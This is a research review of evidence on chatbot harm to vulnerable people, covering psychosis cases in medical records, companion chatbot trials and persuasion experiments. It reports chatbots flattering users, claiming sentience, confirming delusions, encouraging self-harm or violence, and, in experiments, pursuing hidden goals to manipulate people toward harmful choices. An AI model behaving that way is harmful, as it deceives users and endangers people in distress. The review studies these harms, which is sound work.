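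The researchers searched patients' notes for mentions of AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters used the notes to sort 73 patients into three groups. For 28 patients, the notes described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third researcher resolved their disagreements.

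The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, or about one in 7,700. Bergson and colleagues think this is consistent with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. But the Vanderbilt figure is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in general, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbots seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of them. That is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm. The most common were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

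Both studies were limited to what clinicians wrote down, and clinicians may not ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that the cases were "the tip of the iceberg". He also thought part of the rise in recorded cases came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots, so recorded cases probably rose faster than the harm itself.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard teaching hospital, told Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a surge of patients after reading news reports about "AI psychosis", but the surge never came. One psychiatrist's experience is weak evidence, though it fits the low rates in the records. If chatbots were making psychosis much more common, emergency department staff would presumably have noticed.

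### What happens in the worst cases

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed give the most detailed picture of these cases. The 19 people exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The researchers listed 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had an AI model check each message for them.

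Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. At least 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. A typical reply rephrased the user's idea and then told the user how important it was. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

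The chatbots often handled emergencies badly. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in about 10%. They encouraged users' violent thoughts in 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures). One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

We can't use these logs to estimate how often chatbots behave this way, or to determine whether the behaviour causes delusions. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, and left out logs without signs of delusions. They had no comparison group, so the same flattery may be just as common in harmless conversations. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, but it's also possible that people who are already infatuated both write such messages and chat for longer.

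A larger collection of cases covers more than delusions. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports to a support group called the Human Line Project. In 95 of them, people described harm to themselves, and in the other 90, someone else described it, usually a relative or partner. Clinicians read the reports and judged that 55% clearly described delusions. The most common consequences were:

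- isolation (57%)
- the breakdown of a relationship (33%)
- admission to hospital (21%)
- losing a job (17%)

Four of the reports from relatives and others described a suicide. Most of these consequences would hardly show up in a count of psychosis or suicidal intent, because a person can lose their job and their marriage without typing a message that a detector would flag. But people sent in these reports because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users in general.

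### How many of these people did a chatbot harm?

Some of ChatGPT's users would be psychotic or suicidal this week even if chatbots had never existed. Suppose 0.35% of users would have psychosis or mania in a given week anyway, and a fifth of them mention it to ChatGPT. OpenAI would then find signs in 0.07% of its users, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's health. The 0.35% and the fifth are invented, but the example shows why we can't treat OpenAI's figure as a count of people ChatGPT has harmed. To estimate that number, we would need to know how common these problems are among similar people who don't use chatbots.

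Illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone with mania may sleep very little and talk to a chatbot all night. In *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), Julia Sheffield, a co-author of the Vanderbilt study, says that people in early psychosis have confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot that confirms a delusion could make such a person much worse, but they may have gone to it because the psychosis had already begun.

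The Vanderbilt researchers tried to separate these possibilities. They classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and as the subject of the delusions in six. In only three cases did it seem to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. When a chatbot amplifies an illness, the harm it does is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The notes can't show how large that difference was, and it could be anything from a slightly longer hospital stay to a suicide.

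The timing of the cases offers a little evidence that chatbots contribute to the harm. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025, around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations. If chatbots only attracted people who were already ill, we wouldn't expect a particular model to matter.

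But other factors could explain the timing. Many more people were using ChatGPT by then, and the months after GPT-4o's release make up more than half of the Vanderbilt study period. The Human Line Project also began collecting its reports in August 2025, when people would have remembered recent events best.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The evidence does fall short of proof, and controlled trials would be the natural way to get proof for milder outcomes. But constant agreement probably has some effect on delusions. In one case listed in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a woman whose schizophrenia was under control stopped taking her medication after ChatGPT told her she didn't have the illness. A relative could reasonably blame the chatbot for her stopping the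 medication, even though it didn't cause her schizophrenia.

Counting every sign of distress as harm also ignores the people a chatbot helps. OpenAI's 0.15% includes users who tell ChatGPT about a suicide plan, whether it persuades them to call a helpline or encourages them to go through with the plan.

The counts leave out many people whom chatbots may be harming more mildly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, all of which can happen even when no single message looks unsafe. OpenAI's attachment category may catch some of this, but someone who only sleeps an hour less each night probably won't be counted. Few studies focus on psychosis, despite the headlines about it. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health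 harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles, of which only seven were mainly about psychosis.

### Could anyone have identified the victims beforehand?

In some of the best-known cases, the warning signs were obvious. *Lost in Delusion* describes a teenager with schizophrenia who attempted suicide after a chatbot told her to jump in front of a train. It also describes a man with a history of alcoholism and suicide attempts who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed his delusions of persecution.

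Other victims had no such history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who developed delusions while using a chatbot, although she had never had psychosis or mania. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. Warning only people with a history of psychosis would have missed most of the 28.

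Most of the 17 patients with a first psychotic episode had been treated for psychiatric problems before, though. Of all 28 patients, 24 had previously had outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Only four had no previous outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the first-episode patients had received it. Most of them had therefore been in contact with someone who could have warned them about chatbots, if that person had known of the risk.

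The Vanderbilt records don't show how safe chatbots are for people without psychiatric problems, because everyone in them was a mental health patient. Morrin and colleagues' reports are more useful here. Of the 95 people who described harm to themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. The other 45% didn't mention a diagnosis, though some may have had one. Across all 185 reports, 32% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and others had no question about earlier diagnoses.

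Whether 55% is high depends on how many ordinary users have a diagnosis. If 20% do, people with a diagnosis are about five times as likely as other users to end up in such a report. Even then, a warning aimed only at them would miss nearly half of the people harmed.

Targeting safeguards at people with a psychiatric history would reach a huge number of people who were never going to be harmed. Vanderbilt recorded one case of chatbot-linked psychosis for every 7,700 mental health patients. Even if clinicians missed nine cases out of ten, the rate would be one in 770. A psychiatric history may raise the risk a lot, but it is a very poor predictor of who will be badly hurt.

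## Do companion chatbots harm vulnerable people more than others?

Nobody has clearly shown that companion chatbots harm vulnerable people more than others. On average, a few weeks of chatting with one seems to have very little effect. People who choose to chat a lot tend to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but many of them may have been lonely already, and some distressed people seem to feel better while they have a chatbot to talk to. The studies mostly measure mood, loneliness and dependence because they are too small to detect rare, severe harms such as psychosis.

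### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app. The researchers asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text only, a voice with a distant, professional manner, or a more engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal topics such as a treasured memory, practical topics such as budgeting, or whatever the person liked), making nine groups of about 109 people.

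None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. On average, discussing personal memories with an engaging voice chatbot apparently did no more harm than getting typed advice about saving money. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned.

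In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided the same participants into tenths by how long they spent chatting. The heaviest users ended the month socialising less and scoring higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Longer use was also associated with more loneliness, although participants as a whole became less lonely over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the overall drop in loneliness might have happened anyway.

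A separate month-long experiment also suggests that a chatbot's friendliness matters little on average. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots slightly improved people's mood at first, but this wore off. After a month, their effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny average effect, good or bad. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average.)

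### Why nobody was assigned to heavy use

It is hard to test whether heavy chatbot use harms people by randomly assigning half of the participants to use a chatbot heavily. Researchers who suspect that hours of daily chatting harm people can't easily justify telling them to do it, and many participants wouldn't comply. Chatting for two hours as a paid task is also different from chatting for two hours because you can't stop. The MIT and OpenAI researchers set out to compare types of chatbot and conversation, which they could assign fairly easily.

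Random assignment makes the text and voice groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy and light users may have differed from the beginning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. Then 31% of heavy users and 7% of light users would be lonely, even if the chatbot affected no one.

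The researchers accounted for people's initial loneliness, which removes the simplest version of this problem but doesn't rule out the effects of events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more, and the data would look the same as if the chatting had caused the loneliness.

Adjusting for how long people chat can also distort comparisons between chatbot versions. Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who chatted for the same amount of time. But the version people were assigned may have affected how long they chatted. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users. Comparing only people with equal usage therefore undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, so the finding that the assigned versions had no significant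 effects is more trustworthy.

The trial's "heavy" users also didn't chat for very long. The average participant chatted for a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest users averaged less than half an hour. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) cites a report that people on Character.ai averaged more than an hour a day. We can therefore learn little from the trial about someone who spends every evening with a companion. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up finished the trial. If some of the others left because the chatbot upset them, the results make it look less harmful than it was.

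### A few people have most of the emotional conversations

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside the trial. They used AI classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence, without a human reading them. They then looked closely at about 6,000 people who had been among the most active users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

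Emotional use is concentrated in a few people, even among very heavy users. Most very heavy users rarely or never showed most of the signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Heavy use alone doesn't indicate emotional use, since someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours a day might be practising Spanish.

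These figures measure how emotional each person's own conversations were. Unlike the gambling revenue figures, they don't show what percentage of the total came from the top 1% or 5% of users, the total here being all emotional conversations. An emotional conversation also isn't necessarily harmful.

In a survey of 4,076 users, heavy voice users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups didn't. Over time, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a minority's became steadily more emotional. OpenAI didn't have enough information about these people's lives to tell whether the chatbot caused the change.

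### The Replika trial

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) directly tested whether a companion chatbot affects vulnerable people more than others. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. On average, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the word games.

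The researchers identified vulnerable people by combining five scores from the first day: loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and number of current mental health conditions. A computer program sorted the 78 people who had used Replika into two clusters, 31 more vulnerable people and 47 less vulnerable ones. The more vulnerable group did not report a significantly greater effect on their social lives (p = 0.40).

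This result is evidence against the idea that vulnerable people are more affected, and the researchers had committed to the test in advance. But the evidence is weak, for three reasons.

The groups had only 31 and 47 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is quite large, and could easily miss a smaller one. The p-value of 0.40 means that a gap at least this big would turn up 40% of the time if the groups were the same, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

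The vulnerable group was also vulnerable only compared with the other participants. It contained 40% of the Replika users, so it can't have been limited to people with severe problems. The researchers didn't use a clinical cut-off or say how severe anyone's problems were. Some of the 31 may have been very unwell, but a typical member could have been somewhat lonely, with low self-esteem.

The biggest problem is that the test didn't distinguish harm from benefit. Participants rated Replika's effect on their social interactions and relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from 4, the neutral answer, so a 2 and a 6 got the same score. If Replika had hurt every vulnerable person and helped everyone else by the same amount, the test would have found no difference.

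Other results from the trial suggest that people who want company may benefit from a chatbot. Those who most wanted someone to talk to at the start were more likely to see Replika as human-like, and people who saw it that way tended to say it had helped their relationships. Their scores on a broader questionnaire about social health didn't show the same pattern, so they may have enjoyed Replika without their social lives improving.

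People using Replika also reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company right now, and a person who has become lonelier might also say yes.

Replika didn't seem very addictive. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued with it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But six of the 65 Replika users were still using it, and any problem would probably be among people like them rather than the majority who had lost interest.

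### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people seek them out?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) summarises research which found that people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that such use was associated with lower wellbeing. Some of that low wellbeing probably came before the chatbot use and some probably resulted from it, but a survey at one point in time can't show how much.

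Following people for longer gives slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users, and 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored highly at the start usually still did a year later. Those whose scores stayed high had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start.

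The link seemed to be explained mostly by less time spent with other people in person, as we'd expect if chatbots were replacing friends. But the effect was tiny. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense ended up about 0.03 standard deviations lower in wellbeing through continued use, which would move an average person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile. An average this small could still include a few people who did much worse.

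The study also can't show which change came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured people's later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey. A person who became depressed halfway through the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot instead. In that case the depression would have caused the chatbot use, and the chatbot might even have helped a little.

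Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to look at people before and after they took up a companion. They identified 3,451 Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika", then compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They did the same for similar people who used general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. If loneliness appears in 3% more of the Replika users' posts after the change and in 1% more of the comparison group's, this method attributes the extra two percentage points to Replika. (These numbers are invented.)

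Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts and grief after they started using the app. They also wrote more about other people. Because the method looks at changes, it accounts well for people who were always lonelier than average, but poorly for people who took up Replika because something had just gone wrong. A widower who downloads Replika after his wife's death will probably write more about grief and loneliness that year, even if Replika comforts him.

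Some of the distress may also have come from losing a companion. Yuan and colleagues searched for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onwards, and Replika suddenly removed its erotic role-play that February. According to Pang and colleagues, users grieved so intensely that the moderators of a Replika forum pinned suicide hotline numbers.

Do and colleagues examined 30 cases in which companies shut down a companion chatbot, restricted it or changed it in ways that users noticed. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language all rose immediately in the affected Reddit communities, and rose more when the change destroyed more of what people valued in the relationship. This is good evidence that some users are deeply attached, and attachment can be a vulnerability that didn't exist before they used the product. But it doesn't show that using the companion had made them worse off before the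 disruption.

### Do companions help some vulnerable people?

Companion chatbots might help the people we worry about most. Some users interviewed by Yuan and colleagues said a companion had given them emotional support and a safe place to practise social skills. Others said they relied on it too much and withdrew from people.

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, tried to track this process with 102 adults in Australia who had used role-play companions before. The participants chatted with a character for about ten minutes a day for a week, then spent a week without it. The researchers sorted them into four groups using their initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety:

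| Group | People | Depression during the week of use | Depression during the week without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 57 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Lonely and anxious, moderately depressed | 10 | Fell | Rose again, but see below |
| High on all three | 23 | Fell | No clear rise reported |

The three vulnerable groups made up 44% of the participants. This figure doesn't measure how many participants the chatbot harmed or estimate how many companion users in general are vulnerable. The study excluded people with serious mental health conditions and anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so it has no data on those at greatest risk.

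People's moods generally improved during a chat, but the anxious group's mood fell between the first and sixth days. This group had only 12 people, and the researchers tested several stretches of the week, so one statistically significant decline could easily be due to chance.

The rebound in depression is the most worrying result, because it suggests that a companion might give people relief and leave them worse off when they stop using it. But the result came from ten people, and its reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.040, while the test statistic beside it (Z = 1.05) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which isn't significant. The other figures for this group suggest that 0.29 is closer to the correct value.

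We should be just as careful about crediting the companion with the improvement. People who score high on a depression questionnaire one week tend to score lower the next, because some of them were having an unusually bad week. Without a comparison group that didn't chat, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the companion.

The healthy participants had the most conversations that looked dangerous. A filter and two human checkers flagged 24% of their exchanges, mostly for violence or harassment, compared with 6% to 11% in the vulnerable groups. Much of this was probably fighting in stories. A company that looked for vulnerable users by counting violent messages would therefore mostly find healthy people.

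The MIT and OpenAI trial offers another hint of a benefit. Phang and colleagues report that people who began with high emotional dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Because the trial assigned the voice at random, the difference isn't just people recovering from a bad week. But the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, when the voice might already have affected them. The finding also comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so another trial should confirm it before anyone recommends the engaging voice to such users.

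Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that a companion amplifies the user's existing emotional state. If so, that would explain why some people get better and others get worse. A companion that agrees with everything could encourage someone who is growing in confidence, but it could also help someone who is withdrawing from friends justify staying at home.

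This is plausible, and it fits the cases in which chatbots confirmed people's delusions. But the interviews can't test it, because they included only people who were still in such a relationship, not those who had tried one and left. If companions simply amplified whatever people felt, we'd also expect the most depressed role-play users to have become more depressed during their week of chatting, but they didn't. A companion may ease sadness but strengthen beliefs and habits, though nobody has tested this.

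### Heavy use, prior vulnerability or both?

The main studies measured different things, which is part of the reason that they don't give a clear answer:

| Study | Design and length | People | Starting point they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to types of ChatGPT, 4 weeks | 981 | Loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use | Type made no significant difference; people who chose to chat more did worse |
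| Guingrich and Graziano | Random assignment to Replika or word games, 3 weeks | 155 | Five scores, including loneliness and mental health conditions | Vulnerable group reported no greater social impact, good or bad |
| *Beyond Her* | 1 week of role-play and 1 week without, no comparison group | 102 | Depression, loneliness and social anxiety | Depression fell during use in the two most depressed groups |
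| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys about a year apart | 439 | Wellbeing and chatbot use | Sustained use went with slightly lower wellbeing |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reddit posts from a year before and a year after | 3,451 Replika users | Earlier posts | More writing about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts |

Heavy use is the factor most consistently linked to bad outcomes, but the links are small and exist partly because some heavy users were already struggling. Time spent is also a crude measure, since it counts homework help the same as confiding in a fictional romantic partner. Prior vulnerability predicts later loneliness or depression, but it would do so even without chatbots. So far, nobody has shown that it predicts which users get worse because of a chatbot.

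The combination of heavy use and vulnerability is probably the best predictor of harm. Yuan and colleagues cite a study that linked intensive use and frequent confiding to lower wellbeing, particularly among people without much offline support. This makes sense, because close friends may notice when something is wrong. The severe cases in the chat logs and medical records fit this pattern, since many involved very heavy use or a psychiatric history, but we don't know how many similar people chatted just as much without being harmed.

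To show that the combination of heavy use and prior vulnerability matters, a study would have to find more harm in people with both than the sum of the two separate effects. Suppose 1% of people get much lonelier over a year, and either factor alone raises this to 3%. If the effects simply add up, people with both should have a 5% risk, which is the original 1% plus 2 percentage points for each factor. If their risk is 15%, each factor makes the other more dangerous.

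Existing trials are too small to distinguish a 5% risk of a bad outcome from a 15% risk among vulnerable heavy users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most was about 98 people. If a fifth of them were vulnerable, we'd expect one bad outcome in that group of around 20 at a 5% risk and three at a 15% risk, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers could run a larger trial without making anyone use a chatbot more. They could recruit thousands of people who already use companion chatbots heavily, ask a random half to cut down, and see whether the lonely ones benefit most. Participants would have to cut down gradually and with support, since suddenly losing a companion seems to be hard on people who are attached to it.

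## Are some people much easier for an AI to persuade or manipulate?

Some people are probably easier for an AI to manipulate than others, but nobody has found a small, recognisable group of very easy targets. In experiments with short conversations, AI changes the minds of a large share of ordinary adults, and the traits researchers have measured don't predict well who will be persuaded. However, these experiments don't include the people who seem most at risk, and none of them resembles months of nightly conversation with an AI.

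Suppose a chatbot raises support for a policy by 5 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. It may have moved everyone by 5 points, or it may have moved one person in ten by 50 points and the rest not at all. The first pattern would barely affect any individual, but it could decide an election. If 30 million people vote and one side leads by 51% to 49%, the result flips if just over 300,000 people (1% of voters) switch from the leading side to the other. As with the prevention paradox in gambling, small effects on many people add up. The second pattern is more worrying when the subject is someone's savings or mental health, because a 50-point change could ruin that person.

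### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, then gave their opinion again. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the policy experiments, they considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, and in the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements.

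The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In one, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. In another, it had the hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. The third group read the cards, which also favoured one side. This table shows how many of the people who began on the other side had switched by the end:

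| Subject | AI told to manipulate | AI with only a hidden goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

A tiny group of gullible people can't account for the finance result. If 65 in 100 people switch after chatting with the AI and only 35 in 100 similar people switch after reading cards, at least 30 in 100 must have switched because they got the AI instead of the cards. For policy, the minimum is about 18 in 100.

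These figures don't show how far each person moved, though. Someone who went from 49 to 51 counts as switching, while someone who went from 5 to 45 doesn't. So a few people could have moved much further than the rest.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 40% of people who chatted with the AI about policy agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. About 15% donated some of their bonus, compared with 12%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In finance, about 61% staked some of a small bonus on their investment strategy after chatting, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Nobody could lose much, so we can't infer much from the experiments about what people would do with their life savings.

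The AI did worst on health, perhaps partly because the cards did unusually well there. They looked like reviews from other users, which people may find more convincing than a summary of analysts' opinions. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, they were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, even though their existing opinions strengthened less often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

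That's sensible advice, but these comparisons don't show that Indians are easier for an AI to persuade, because they combine all the conditions, including the cards. Indian participants might simply be more willing to sign petitions, in which case the countries would differ even if the AI had the same effect in each. A better test would compare the gap between the AI and the cards across countries.

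The study doesn't report how susceptibility varied between individuals. The researchers asked participants about their familiarity with AI and attitudes to it, and asked those in the finance experiments about their financial knowledge and appetite for risk, but they published results by topic, condition and country. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people, and settings such as companionship and romance, to future research.

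Their results on tactics are also consistent with a small group being much easier to manipulate. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's opinions. But a tactic that puts off most people might still work very well on a few anxious people, and an average wouldn't reveal that.

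### A trial that excluded vulnerable people

Sabour and colleagues came closer to testing harmful advice. Their 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as falling out with a close friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive features the buyer didn't need, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

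People rated the options, talked to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The neutral assistant tried to help. One manipulative assistant had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the other had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial situations, people shifted towards a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the first manipulative assistant, 59.6% with the second, and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% instead of 61.4%, and 35.8% instead of 28.3%.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8% respectively. Whichever financial figures are right, the manipulative assistants must have affected at least a quarter of the people who used them.

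Most people didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial group, 86.8% of those who talked to the first manipulative assistant found it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The assistant with the list of tactics was no more effective, but 28.9% of its users mentioned such signs. The first assistant may therefore be more dangerous, because fewer users seemed to notice its manipulation.

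The trial excluded people with health conditions, so it can't show whether people with depression, for example, are easier to manipulate than others.

The excluded people could be much more susceptible without raising the overall rate much. Suppose they make up 20% of the population and would shift towards a harmful option 90% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone else. Including them would raise the overall rate only to about 67%. They might also be no more susceptible than anyone else, and we can't tell from this trial.

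The differences between the remaining participants were mostly weak. In the financial situations, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts (p = 0.03). Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed to do worse, but neither result was statistically significant. In the emotional situations, people who felt more bound by social obligations did better. The researchers tested many traits with only about 39 people for each combination of subject and assistant, so some of these links are probably due to chance. A group of 39 would also include only about two people from the most susceptible 5%.

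### Does political persuasion work equally well on everyone?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people's views by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

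Telling a model about the person it was talking to hardly made it more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes nine further facts, such as age and political party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, while telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence increased it by more than 2 points.

If different arguments worked on different people, we might expect personal information to help more than it did. The result fits the idea that similar arguments work on most people. But it doesn't rule out a group who are easily persuaded by almost anything, because a model wouldn't need personal information to persuade them.

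Later studies are consistent with this but don't resolve the question. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.203 on yes-or-no questions for AI, compared with 0.135 for human persuasion. If a yes scored 1 and a no scored 0, as is usual, the AI changed the answers of at least one person in five. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares people who already supported a petition with those who didn't, but prior support isn't the kind of vulnerability at issue here.

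Older evidence suggests that political messages affect different groups similarly. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) draws on many randomised experiments to argue that people move a little towards the information they receive, whichever side they start on. For example, an argument for immigration increases support for it about as much among opponents as among supporters. The book also argues that messages people dislike hardly ever make them more attached to their original view, contrary to the main rival theory.

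Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, found much the same with real adverts. They tested 49 adverts from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small whatever the advert said, whoever paid for it and whichever party the viewer supported.

This work makes it unlikely that, for example, Republicans are far more persuadable than Democrats. But it compares the averages of large groups, which can be equal even if the people within each group differ greatly. If one in ten Republicans and one in ten Democrats were extremely suggestible, the two parties' average opinions would still move in parallel. Coppock also acknowledges that it would be far too broad to claim that persuasion works this way for everyone, whatever the message.

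### Which traits predict who gives way?

The best evidence on traits comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right. In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was usually GPT-4.5.

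The students also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure how easily people are persuaded. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to give way. A student two standard deviations above average, roughly in the top 2%, would therefore be about 8 points more likely to give way than an average student. That difference is real but far too small to identify a small group of easy victims.

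People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the AI. Knowing about the subject didn't seem to help, even though students who rated themselves as more expert had given more correct answers at the start.

The situation mattered much more than the person. Among people whose first answer was correct, the AI could persuade about 82% of those who had been 50% confident to abandon it, but only about 60% of those who had been 90% confident. Feedback also made a large difference. In the third experiment, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded 48% of students who hadn't been told it was wrong, but only 21% of those who had seen the correct answers.

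Almost anyone may be easy to mislead when they're unsure of something and can't check it. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) similarly suggests that vulnerability to manipulation isn't necessarily a fixed trait, based on an experiment on how requests are worded. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which were still present a week later.

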